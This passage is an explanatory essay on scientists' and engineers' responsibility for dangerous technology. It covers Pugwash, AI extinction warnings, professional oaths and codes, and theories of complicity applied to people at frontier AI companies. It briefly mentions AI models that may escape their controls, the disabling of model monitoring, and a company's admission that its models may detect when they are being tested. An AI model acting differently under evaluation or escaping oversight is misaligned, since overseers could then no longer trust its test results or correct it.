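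The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who took part in Pugwash, helped to persuade the Nixon administration to renounce biological weapons in 1969. He knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard, so he may not have needed Pugwash to reach him. Pugwash groups also spent years studying how inspections might work for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but the convention included none. The conferences let scientists talk to each other but gave them no way to check what a government was hiding, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the convention on a huge scale.

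In 1972 Millionshchikov listed all three treaties, and others, among Pugwash's results. Historians value his report because so few Soviet records are open, but Evangelista and colleagues point out that he was trying to justify continued state funding. Kraft and colleagues say Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. They add that informal talks are hard to assess and that many relevant papers remain classified. Hostile critics called Pugwash a communist front, but that charge is hard to reconcile with the missile treaty, where the Americans did most of the persuading.

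The treaty was also an odd success for an organisation that began with the Manifesto, because it kept each side able to destroy the other, on the theory that this would deter both. Japanese participants, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, had objected in the 1960s that the Americans and Soviets were taking deterrence for granted. Scientists who want officials to listen may have to leave out part of their message.

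### Warnings about AI

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it. He shared the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024, and that December he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent.

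At the end of May 2023, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement's brevity helped attract signatures, but it left out how likely extinction was, what might cause it and what anyone should do, so signing did not require any company to change its plans.

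The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in October 2025, in a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and tens of thousands of others signed it, but the heads of the three companies did not.

In July 2026 Pugwash helped organise a meeting near Rome on AI and nuclear war. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports more than 200 participants, including experts from the same three companies. More than a dozen Nobel laureates signed the meeting's Rome Declaration on 16 July, according to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026). *Humanity at the Threshold* (The Elders, 2026) lists signatories who were not scientists, including Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and the Congolese doctor Denis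 Mukwege.

The declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), ends with the Manifesto's appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". Its signatories want a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command systems, and they insist that no automated system should make the final decision to launch. They also say that nobody should start fully automated self-improvement in AI without the means to monitor and halt it. This is more specific than the 2023 sentence, but each company could still decide that its own means were good enough. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, quoted by Clarke, said the declaration's practical value "will depend on what follows".

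### Whether builders should advise on policy

The complaint that scientists use their status to sway policy debates is partly fair to the Manifesto, whose signatories had no special knowledge of whether a ban on hydrogen bombs would survive the outbreak of war. It mostly doesn't apply to the first half of the Göttingen declaration, which corrected the chancellor on a matter of physics.

If the builders of a dangerous technology reported only facts, they would often leave out what people most need to know. Legislators who hear that an AI model may escape its controls will ask whether anything could stop it, and answering them takes technical knowledge. A useful warning separates what the builders have observed from what they expect and what they recommend, so that a reader can accept the observations and still reject the recommendations.

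Experts disagree more about AI than they did about fallout, and a warning should also report that disagreement. Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher whom Hall interviewed, sees the break-ins so far as security incidents and thinks better security practice may be a more attainable place to start. Nidhi Aggarwal, of the security company HackerOne, stresses how much thousands of cooperating agents could do. Either could recommend tighter controls now without first settling whether AI will kill everyone.

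### The charge of advertising

A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extremely powerful. Investors may like that, and a rich company may find it easier than a new one to afford the regulation written to meet the danger. On the day of the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected that its industry signatories were the people best placed to use AI to gather wealth and power. They thought the rules those leaders proposed would strengthen their position, and that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm AI was already doing.

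A warning can be true even if the speaker has a bad motive. The Göttingen Eighteen became famous by signing their manifesto, but what they said about tactical nuclear weapons was correct. Motive matters when listeners can't check the claim themselves, as is largely the case with unreleased AI models. They should then give more weight to people with less to gain, such as Hinton, or to companies that disclose something embarrassing about themselves.

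Listeners can also consider what the speaker asks for. The heads of the companies signed the statement that required nothing of them but did not sign the one that would have stopped their most ambitious work. That supports the charge, though they may also have believed that a prohibition would fail or would give the lead to someone worse. Whether regulation favours large companies depends on the rule. A costly licence for every developer would protect them, but California's law puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, so a large company that supports such a law accepts a burden that its small rivals escape.

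Lazar and colleagues argued that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. Since they had not, they presumably thought the danger was a long way off. That was a fair inference in 2023, but it is harder to make about people like Hubinger, who now think there is a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within ten years.

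### Blame after a public warning

Developers who warn the public about a dangerous technology but keep building it give their critics the best evidence against them, because they can't later claim ignorance. It may seem unfair to hold their honesty against them, and it would be foolish to make silence safer than warning. American courts face a similar problem when someone repairs a staircase or adds a warning sign after an accident. They generally refuse to treat the improvement as proof of earlier negligence, partly because people might otherwise leave hazards unrepaired.

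A builder's blame depends on what the builder knew, and a warning only reveals that knowledge. Suppose two engineers do the same dangerous work and both privately put the risk at 10 percent. One says so in public and the other keeps quiet. They are equally reckless about the work, but the second has also hidden the risk from everyone else, so she deserves more blame, even though nobody may ever prove what she knew.

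Whether a warning makes up for any of the danger depends on what other people can do with it. If a driver is speeding through a crowd, sounding his horn is better than not sounding it, because some people will jump clear, but he should still brake. Nobody can jump clear of human extinction, so a warning about it helps only if it leads someone to prevent it. A warning from someone building a dangerous technology therefore counts for more when it contains details that a government could act on, and for much less if the builder's company then lobbies against that action.

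The credit someone deserves for a warning also depends on whether he has the power to slow the work. A chief executive such as Amodei can slow his company himself, so when he warns the public instead, he is asking others to do something he could at least begin. Hubinger can withhold his own work and argue with his managers, but he can't halt the company's training runs. Speaking publicly is a larger part of what he can do, so it should count for more in his favour than the same words would in Amodei's.

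## Writing the duty into codes and oaths

Scientists and engineers who object, resign or speak out mostly act on their own view of their duty. In contrast, a doctor told by a hospital manager to discharge a plainly dying patient could answer that her profession forbids it and that she might lose her licence. For more than half a century, people have tried to give scientists and engineers similar backing, usually through an oath or a code of conduct.

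### What doctors have and AI researchers lack

A moral duty becomes a professional one when a profession has a clear boundary between members and outsiders, a written code, training in that code, and a body that can expel people who break it. Medicine has all of these. In Britain a doctor needs a licence from the General Medical Council, medical students learn its standards, and a tribunal can strike a doctor off. Kremer notes in *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues* that associations have used codes to establish their status as professions, or to convince the public that they deserve to regulate themselves. A code can therefore serve the interests of a profession's members even if nobody enforces it.

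Engineering is only partly a profession in this sense. An American engineer needs a state licence to approve the design of a public building. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible for the design. But states exempt most engineers who work for manufacturers, so someone who designs cars may have no licence for a state to revoke. Licensing is rare in software. American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after 81 people had taken it.

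AI researchers need no licence either, so Hubinger couldn't lose one for carelessly training a dangerous model. No professional body would support him if he refused Anthropic's order to skip a safety test. Irving Lerch, writing for the American Physical Society in 2001, explained the difference by saying that professions commit themselves to the public welfare, whereas the sciences have not traditionally served the public directly. That explanation doesn't fit AI companies, which sell their models to millions of people.

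### Oaths for scientists

In a 1968 lecture in Vienna, later printed as *The moral responsibility of the scientist* (Popper, 1971), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed an oath modelled on the Hippocratic one. He noted that the ancient oath was for apprentices, so he wanted students to take his at the start of their training. They would pledge to help knowledge grow, to respect other scientists, to be loyal to their teachers and, above all, to be loyal to humanity.

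Popper's oath is useful because it ranks loyalty to humanity above loyalty to colleagues. In July 1945 Teller consulted Oppenheimer about Szilárd's petition and did not circulate it. Under the oath, deference to a senior colleague would have been a poor reason to hold it back. But the oath wouldn't have settled whether the petition was right, since Oppenheimer could have replied that using the bomb served humanity too.

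The American Association for the Advancement of Science counted sixteen oaths for scientists or engineers proposed in the twentieth century, most of them after 1970. The Scientist's *Scientists Urged to Sign Ethics Oath* reports that one British version had nineteen initial signatories, including three Nobel laureates. Science for Peace describes a proposal by two physicists that authors add a note to every paper saying they did not want any agency to benefit militarily from it, though such a note would not stop an army from reading the paper.

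Rotblat took up the idea in the 1990s, and in 1999 he endorsed a pledge written by the American student branch of Pugwash. Graduates promise to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act, and not to use their education for any purpose "intended to harm human beings or the environment". Rotblat thought nobody who took the pledge could work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He also wanted universities to teach ethics before students took it, and national academies to set up committees that would examine the long-term dangers of proposed research, as hospital committees examine the risk to patients.

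The word "intended" limits the pledge to malice, which is rare among people who build dangerous technologies, and leaves out recklessness and negligence, the usual charges against them. Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to prevent Germany from using a bomb, so he could have taken the pledge sincerely and still gone to Los Alamos. Likewise, an engineer who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone doesn't intend that outcome.

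### Codes for programmers and biologists

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, adopted its first code in 1972 and revised it in 2018. Members must avoid harm and report signs of risk in a system. If their leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", but the code also warns against careless reporting. The code also requires thorough evaluations of computer systems, including their possible risks. *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* (Wright, 2007) quotes the same requirement from the 1992 version. The 2018 revision added that machine learning calls for extraordinary care, and that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the system needs frequent reassessment or "should not be deployed".

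That last clause goes further than most codes, but an AI company could satisfy it by testing its models often, whatever the tests found. The ACM can expel a member who breaks the code, but an expelled member can still write software.

Biologists have the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, which Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and a global network of science academies drew up with scientists from about twenty countries. The guidelines are ten principles that institutions can use to write their own codes. Under them, scientists have a special responsibility to guard against misuse and should consider security at every stage of research, much as Douglas argued. Scientists and journals should also weigh benefit against harm before publishing. The principles don't specify how much danger is too much, so the mousepox team could have followed them in good faith and still published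 everything. The guidelines' main achievement may be that Chinese and American institutions agreed on them.

### Universities that refuse military work

A civil clause commits a university or laboratory to research for peaceful purposes only. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) traces the first German one to the Technical University of Berlin in 1946. The university had contributed to the V-2 rocket programme, and the occupying powers barred it from military research. More than 70 German universities and research institutions now have such clauses, and many adopted them voluntarily after long debate. The convention that founded CERN in the 1950s also excludes "work for military requirements".

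A civil clause has two advantages over an oath. It is fairly easy to tell whether the defence ministry is paying for a project, and a researcher who doesn't want the work needn't refuse it alone. But governments can undo these clauses. Bavaria passed a law in 2024 that excludes them and pushes universities to cooperate with the army. In the same year the directors of DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg, asked whether its restriction to civilian research was still appropriate, and opponents there started a petition. Some clauses may also violate the freedom of research in the German constitution.

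Japan offers some evidence about whether such commitments affect behaviour. The Science Council of Japan declared in 1950, and again in 1967, that it would never take part in research for war. In 2015 the defence ministry began to fund university projects directly, and in 2017 the council reaffirmed both statements and criticised the scheme. University applications to the fund fell from 58 in 2015 to 12 in 2018, but most of the fall came before the 2017 statement, and applications have since risen again. The older norm and the public argument over it therefore probably mattered more than the 2017 statement.

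Civil clauses would have done little about several of the dangers in biology and AI. The ferret experiments were civilian health research, and private companies build frontier AI mostly for civilian customers. A joint committee of two leading German scientific bodies likewise judged the clauses' focus on military research too narrow for dual-use problems.

### Whether reading a code changes decisions

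In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half were told only that the company had strong ethical standards. The others were told that its culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in eleven short scenarios drawn mostly from programmers' online questions and an earlier study.

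The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any scenario, among either students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the cars' software detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write test-evading software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

This is discouraging, but it doesn't prove that codes have no effect. With about fifty professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of nearly 30 percentage points. In the scenario about a responsibility to report, 71 percent of professionals with the code and 59 percent of those without it chose the same option out of two. That gap could easily be due to chance, or it could be a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. The control group had also heard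 that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics. Participants also had no jobs at risk and no colleagues to consult.

Earlier research on whether codes change behavior is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. They also cite a study of computing staff in which codes did little to prevent misuse, while a tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. A later review, *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concludes that several studies support the view that guidelines alone don't change professionals' decisions. One likely reason, according to *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), is that codes often lack guidance a developer can act on.

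Oaths have done somewhat better in experiments on honesty. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested 21 oaths on more than 21,000 people who could gain money by under-reporting their income in a game. Ten of the oaths reduced cheating by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. But everyone in that game knew what counted as cheating, whereas builders often disagree about which act would break their promise.

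In the Volkswagen scenario, 19 students mentioned the real scandal afterwards. None of them had been willing to write the software, while 12 of the other 44 had been. Students who follow the news may just be more careful people. But if knowing about the scandal made the difference, an AI company might do better to teach new engineers about Castle Bravo or the Hugging Face attack than to give them a list of principles.

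### Something for a dissenter to point to

The best reason for an oath is that it could help someone who already wants to refuse. An engineer who won't switch off a monitoring system has to defend her personal judgment against her manager's. If everyone in the field had sworn not to do it, she could point to a rule that the manager had accepted too. An oath could also help people refuse together. Ten engineers might each be willing to refuse if the others did, but not know that the others were willing. They would learn this from a public list of people who had taken the oath.

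Both benefits depend on precise wording. Lewis Wolpert, a biologist who opposed Rotblat's pledge in 2002, took it to mean that no scientist should ever work for the army or the defence industry, though Rotblat had named only chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If two careful readers disagree about whether an oath allows someone to work on a radar, a manager can easily argue that it permits the work he has ordered.

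Wolpert also asked what would have happened if Western scientists had refused to build the atomic bomb and Germany had built one. This is the race argument again, and it counts against a pledge that only scrupulous scientists would keep. It counts much less against a promise to report failed tests honestly, which a scientist could keep even during a war. Wolpert also objected that scientists shouldn't decide alone on matters affecting the public. That objection applies to an oath that would have scientists set policy, but not to one that obliges them to tell the public what they know.

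Other critics fear that oaths will make scientists look good without changing what they do. Companies can use codes in the same way, to deflect criticism while carrying on as before. Medicine's long tradition of oaths didn't prevent the crimes of Josef Mengele, who experimented on twins at Auschwitz. Coller (2006) points out in *The physician-scientist, the state, and the oath* that Mengele held both a medical degree and a doctorate. But an oath with real penalties could be used to punish people for their politics. Lerch recalls that many American scientists distrusted oaths because loyalty oaths were used in the 1950s to purge socialists from universities.

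An oath is worth having if it names particular acts, but a general wish to do good is close to worthless. Since 2022, France has required people receiving a doctorate to swear an oath on scientific integrity. The oath has a clear subject, but it covers how scientists do research, not whether they should do it.

### A code that could bind frontier AI

A binding code for AI would first have to define whom it covers. Qualifications are little help, because physicists, mathematicians and self-taught programmers all train models. The Netherlands solved a similar problem in banking by defining coverage by employer. Since 2015, everyone who works for a Dutch bank has had to take an oath and accept disciplinary rules. An independent body can fine offenders up to €25,000 or ban them from the sector for up to three years. Many of its cases concern minor misconduct, such as looking up a customer's account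 without a reason, so it is unclear whether the system would restrain a chief executive. Still, the Dutch example shows that a government can create a group of workers subject to professional discipline where no traditional profession existed. An AI code could likewise cover everyone who trains or tests models at a frontier company, and the executives who direct them.

The code would then have to name acts that an outsider could check. Members might promise not to:

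- continue a training run after a model has failed a safety test that the company had agreed in advance would stop it
- disable or weaken the monitoring of a model without telling the outside evaluators
- publish a safety report that omits a serious failure they know about
- take over a task that a colleague has refused under the code, until the disciplinary board has ruled on the refusal.

The last promise would weaken the replaceability argument, since a manager could no longer simply hand the task to the next engineer.

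The board would need its own technical staff, access to confidential records, the power to suspend people, and independence from the companies that would otherwise supply most of its experts. In *A Code of Ethics on Arms R&D for Scientists and Engineers*, Paldy (2015) proposed review processes and protection for people who report violations. He tied his code to existing arms control agreements and international law, so researchers could look up what was forbidden. AI has no comparable treaty yet, so the board would have to rely on national law or on safety standards the companies had already accepted.

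A voluntary association couldn't enforce such a code, because companies could hire people who hadn't joined. Atiyah and colleagues made the same point about dangerous research in general, writing that a gentleman's agreement "is not as good as a binding international convention". They also described a draft treaty that would make individuals criminally responsible, wherever they were, for knowingly giving substantial help to a biological or chemical weapons programme. Licensing by one country would have a similar gap, because a researcher banned in California could work in another country, and a dangerous model trained there would threaten Californians too.

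Licensing can do harm even where it works. Established members can use it to keep newcomers out, and a government could use it to silence critics, which is a serious worry when the critics are the employees most likely to warn the public. Limiting the grounds for suspension to a short list of acts would reduce both risks.

Most proposals would bind companies rather than individuals. Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. Congress has not created one. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the closest thing to a code for frontier AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess catastrophic risks before releasing a model, report serious incidents, and not retaliate against employees who raise concerns with the authorities.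 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

No comparable code for individual AI researchers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. It is better to start by regulating companies, since they control the computers and decide when to release a model. But a fine falls mainly on shareholders, and a manager who ordered the monitoring switched off could start at a rival company the next month.

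## Grading responsibility within an AI company

A disciplinary board that suspended a manager for switching off a model's monitoring would still have to judge the people around him, such as the engineer who carried out the order, the colleague who noticed and kept quiet, and the executive who set the deadline. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If one of its models caused a catastrophe, nearly all of them could truthfully say that somebody else made the decisions that mattered.

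### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described what he called the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. He thought that both of the usual solutions distort what responsibility means.

One way to assign responsibility within an AI company is to blame whoever is at the top. This has some appeal, since a chief executive accepts the power and the pay. But it would blame him for things his staff hid from him, and it would excuse a researcher who faked a safety test, on the grounds that she wasn't in charge. The other way is to blame everyone equally, which makes a payroll clerk as responsible as the head of training. This benefits the people who made the dangerous decisions, because blame spread over 5,300 people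 hardly affects any of them.

Thompson preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome, and whether she acted knowingly and freely. The excuse "someone else would have done it" concerns causation, "nobody told me" concerns knowledge, and "I had no choice" concerns freedom. Courts routinely test such excuses person by person, although the process is slow.

### Taking part without making a difference

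In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz examines cases where people can truthfully say that they made no difference to a harm. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, describes two common-sense assumptions that lead to trouble in such cases: that a person is accountable for a harm only if she made a difference to it, and only if she could have controlled whether it happened. When hundreds of aircraft bombed Dresden in February 1945, the fires killed tens of thousands of people. Any one crew could have stayed at home without changing the result, so on these assumptions no airman is accountable for the deaths.

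Kutz proposed instead that a person is accountable for the wrong a group does if she intentionally takes part in it, regardless of how much difference her part makes. To take part, she has to intend to do her share of something the group is doing together, but she needn't like the goal. One of his cases is an engineer who helps design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system.

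At an AI company this principle covers nearly everybody, since the people who write training code, negotiate for data centres and draft advertisements all know they are helping to produce the next model. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* disagrees with Kutz about the grounds for complicity, arguing that professionals can be complicit because their roles depend on their organisation's principles. On that view, a researcher who secretly hoped her company would fail could still be complicit, because her job makes sense only as part of the company's plan.

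We can't use a principle that covers nearly everyone to decide who is most to blame. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan separate the scope of a person's blame, meaning how much of the group's conduct she answers for, from its degree. The scope widens when she shares intentions or common knowledge with colleagues, or influences them, and much of this is luck. The degree is mostly under her control. A new recruit in a close-knit team may therefore deserve slight blame for a wide range of the team's conduct.

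### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin tried to measure the degree of blame. They had aid work in mind, where feeding refugees can also mean supplying a warlord. Their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) argues that contributing to a wrong can be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. Their later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), uses "complicity" only for a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit the wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for it.

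Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for the blame that a complicit person deserves:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

- CB is complicit blameworthiness, before anyone considers whether a greater good justified the act.
- BF, the badness factor, is how bad the main wrong is. It leaves out how blameworthy the main wrongdoer is.
- RF, the responsibility factor, depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, whether she knew that she was contributing, and whether she knew that the main act was wrong. It is enough that she could and should have known. If any of these conditions fails completely, RF is zero.
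- CF, the contribution factor, is how much her act contributed or might have contributed.
- SP, shared purpose, is how far she wanted what the main wrongdoer wanted.

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an RF of zero, so he deserves no blame. Reagle also considers an engineer complicit if she helps to build an oppressive system because her employer threatens to fire her. The threat reduces her RF, but not to zero if she could easily find another job.

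One part of the contribution factor is centrality, which Lepora and Goodin define as the share of the likely ways the wrong could happen that would require the person's act. If a company could train a dangerous model in ten equally likely ways, and two of them required a particular engineer's work, her centrality would be 0.2. They judge this by what people could have expected at the time, so a back-up assassin counts as a contributor even if the first assassin's shot kills. Contributions also weigh more if they come late in the chain of causes, if nobody can reverse them, or if the contributor helped make the plan. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb with one who does a technical job on it purely for pay. Both are complicit in producing weapons of mass destruction, but in very different roles.

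Sharing a wrongdoer's purpose makes complicity worse, but a person can be complicit without sharing it. Soyo_Kim (2025), in *Lepora and Goodin (2013). On Complicity and Compromise (5) Responsibility for Complicity*, reproduces a passage about a wife who drugs her husband so she can meet her lover. A doctor who knows the plan prescribes the drug for a huge fee. He doesn't care whether the plan works, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to buy another, yet he is plainly complicit. An engineer who joins an AI company only for the salary is in the doctor's position if the company's work is wrong.

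### Five people and one company

Suppose a company is training models so fast that it exposes everyone to an unreasonable risk of death. That is the main wrong, and it gets a BF of 100. RF and CF run from 0 to 1, and SP from 0 to 10. The scales and all the values below are invented.

| Person | RF | CF | SP | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 1 | 1 | 10 | 110 |
| Pretraining researcher | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 13.5 |
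| Early investor | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 11.4 |
| Safety researcher | 0.9 | 0.03 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Holder of an index fund | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0.0001 |

The pretraining researcher chose her job freely and has heard her chief executive talk about extinction, so her RF is high. Her CF is low because her colleagues could do most of her work without her. She wants a more powerful model soon, though she would like it to be safe. The safety researcher knows just as much but dislikes the pace, and she contributes to the wrong mainly by making the product easier to sell. Someone as senior as Hubinger would have a higher CF than the safety researcher because his reputation is worth more to the company.

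The early investor put in money when the company could hardly have started without it, but had less reason than an employee to know what the company would do. The index-fund holder may not know that she owns any of the company. The chief executive is a co-principal, so a formula for accomplices doesn't strictly apply to him, and his score is included for comparison.

The safety researcher's 3.6 doesn't show that she should resign. If her work prevents more harm than it causes, she may be right to stay. Lepora and Goodin would still call the harmful part of her contribution wrong, even if her intentions were good.

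The gaps between people's totals depend on the scales. If shared purpose ran from 0 to 100 and everyone's score rose tenfold to match, the chief executive would total 200 and the pretraining researcher 54. He would then be about four times as blameworthy as she is, instead of eight, though the order of the five would stay the same. Oddly, the formula's second term leaves out BF, so on a fixed scale, sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's. The formula is useful for checking that no factor has been forgotten, but its totals should not be read as measurements.

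### Where the two theories disagree

The theories disagree about a project with far more engineers than it needs, which is the case most like Parfit's two gunmen. Each engineer's work would be necessary in hardly any of the ways the project might go, so by the formula her contribution is close to zero and she escapes most of the blame. Kutz would still hold every engineer accountable. Lepora and Goodin can reply that each might turn out to be necessary, as one marksman in a firing squad would be if the other rifles jammed, but that chance shrinks as the team grows. Kutz seems right here, because a company shouldn't be able to reduce its employees' responsibility by overstaffing.

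The theories also differ about outsiders. A firm that rents computers to an AI company has its own plans and doesn't do its share of anyone else's, so on Kutz's account it is harder to say that the firm takes part in what the AI company does. Lepora and Goodin, who criticise Kutz for conflating participating with contributing, require only a knowing contribution. In their example, someone who gives money to a Boy Scout troop contributes to its project without joining the troop. Investors contribute to a company in the same way, so Lepora and Goodin's formula is the better guide for them.

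Kutz's principle is most useful for deciding who has to explain why they work at the company, and Lepora and Goodin's formula for deciding how good the explanation has to be. A payroll clerk should have some answer if a friend asks why she works there, but it can be short.

### The Zyklon B trial

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a small firm that distributed the poison gas Zyklon B. Science for Peace uses this gas as its example of a crime resting on scientific knowledge. The gas was ordinarily used to kill lice, and the SS was among the firm's customers. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947) identifies the accused as the owner, Bruno Tesch, his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and the senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. The prosecution charged them with supplying gas that they knew the SS was using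 to kill prisoners. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death and acquitted Drosihn.

All three denied knowing. There was direct evidence against Tesch. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a report in which Tesch proposed killing Jews by the method the firm used on vermin and promised to train SS men to use it. There was no such evidence against Weinbacher, but he ran the firm for about 200 days a year while Tesch travelled, and he earned a commission on its profits. In a statement held by The National Archives, Tesch said that all incoming orders went through Weinbacher's hands. The judge advocate, who advised the court, thought the real strength of the prosecution's case lay in how the firm worked. The question was whether competent businessmen would have failed to notice how much gas was going to Auschwitz, which by early 1944 was nearly two tons a month.

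Drosihn inspected delousing chambers and had visited several camps. He claimed to have told Tesch that he had seen things there contrary to human dignity. The judge advocate asked whether Drosihn could influence or prevent the supply of gas to Auschwitz. If he couldn't, he was not guilty, regardless of what he knew.

The United Nations War Crimes Commission records no reasons for the verdict, but that question suggests what separated Drosihn from the other two. Weinbacher's lawyer had complained that his client was only an employee, like the bookkeeper and a stenographer, who had testified that they also knew but weren't being prosecuted. The complaint failed, presumably because Weinbacher, unlike them, could have stopped a delivery. Tesch's lawyer pleaded unsuccessfully for a lighter sentence on the ground that the SS would have achieved its aims by other means.

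The law applied in Hamburg was closer to Lepora and Goodin than to Kutz, since the charge required knowledge and a contribution but no shared purpose. On Kutz's principle, Drosihn would at least have had a case to answer if he knew, because he took part in the firm's work. He may have had one even without that principle. According to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017), he had himself given courses to the SS, which he denied in court, and he returned to the firm as a partner after the trial. His acquittal reflects the prosecution's failure to prove his influence on sales and doesn't show that he behaved well.

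Comparing anyone to these men is inflammatory, and most of the comparison fails for AI companies. The SS meant to kill, and the gas it used in the gas chambers was certain to kill. Nobody at an AI company is trying to kill anyone, and informed people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so the most serious charge that could be made is recklessness. Tesch also supplied a wrongdoer outside his firm, whereas the managers of an AI company run the dangerous system themselves.

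The court's two tests are still useful for much lesser wrongs. An executive whose job is to read the safety reports can't excuse himself by saying he didn't read them. It matters whether a technician could have delayed a release, though morally she also has options the court ignored, such as warning someone.

### What investors and suppliers make possible

Training the largest models costs billions of dollars, so the people who provide the money and the computers contribute more than most employees do. How much an investor contributes depends on when she invests. Anthropic's founders needed their first backers in 2021 to start the company. By June 2026, thezvi reports, the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so another million made little difference. But it had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, a promise it could hardly have made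 if investors had lost interest.

It also matters who gets the money. In the share sale of November 2026, Anthropic (2026) sold 956 million shares at $83 each, for about $79 billion before fees. Existing shareholders sold another 24 million, from which the company received nothing. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) identifies these sellers as the seven founders, whose shares would have brought them nearly $2 billion. Someone who bought shares on the Nasdaq afterwards paid another investor and helped the company only by supporting the share price, which makes it easier for the company to sell more shares later and to pay staff with them.

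Few of these people can tell the company what to do. thezvi explains that one special share, which the founders control together, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. Even if every public shareholder voted for a pause, the founders could outvote them. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares. An investor's real choice is therefore whether to buy or sell. While she holds shares, she is more like Drosihn than Weinbacher, except that she collects the profits.

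People who hold index funds have even less choice. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 21 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Funds that track the index will then have to own its stock, so millions of savers will hold a tiny share of the company without having chosen to. They could reasonably switch to a fund that excludes it, but it is hard to see a strong duty to do so when the effect is so small.

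Suppliers have more power than savers but get less attention. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by 2029. A supplier on that scale can ask for conditions before it signs, such as having outside evaluators test a model before the next training run begins. Musk has publicly agreed with Amodei about slowing down, and selling a competitor more than $3 billion of computing a month gives him a chance to act on that view.

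### What the prospectus told buyers

A company that sells shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus describing the risks. Anthropic published its prospectus in late October 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 pages of risks in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic told buyers that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In an earlier draft, described in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the company admitted that models may detect when it is testing them, which limits its ability to judge whether they are safe.

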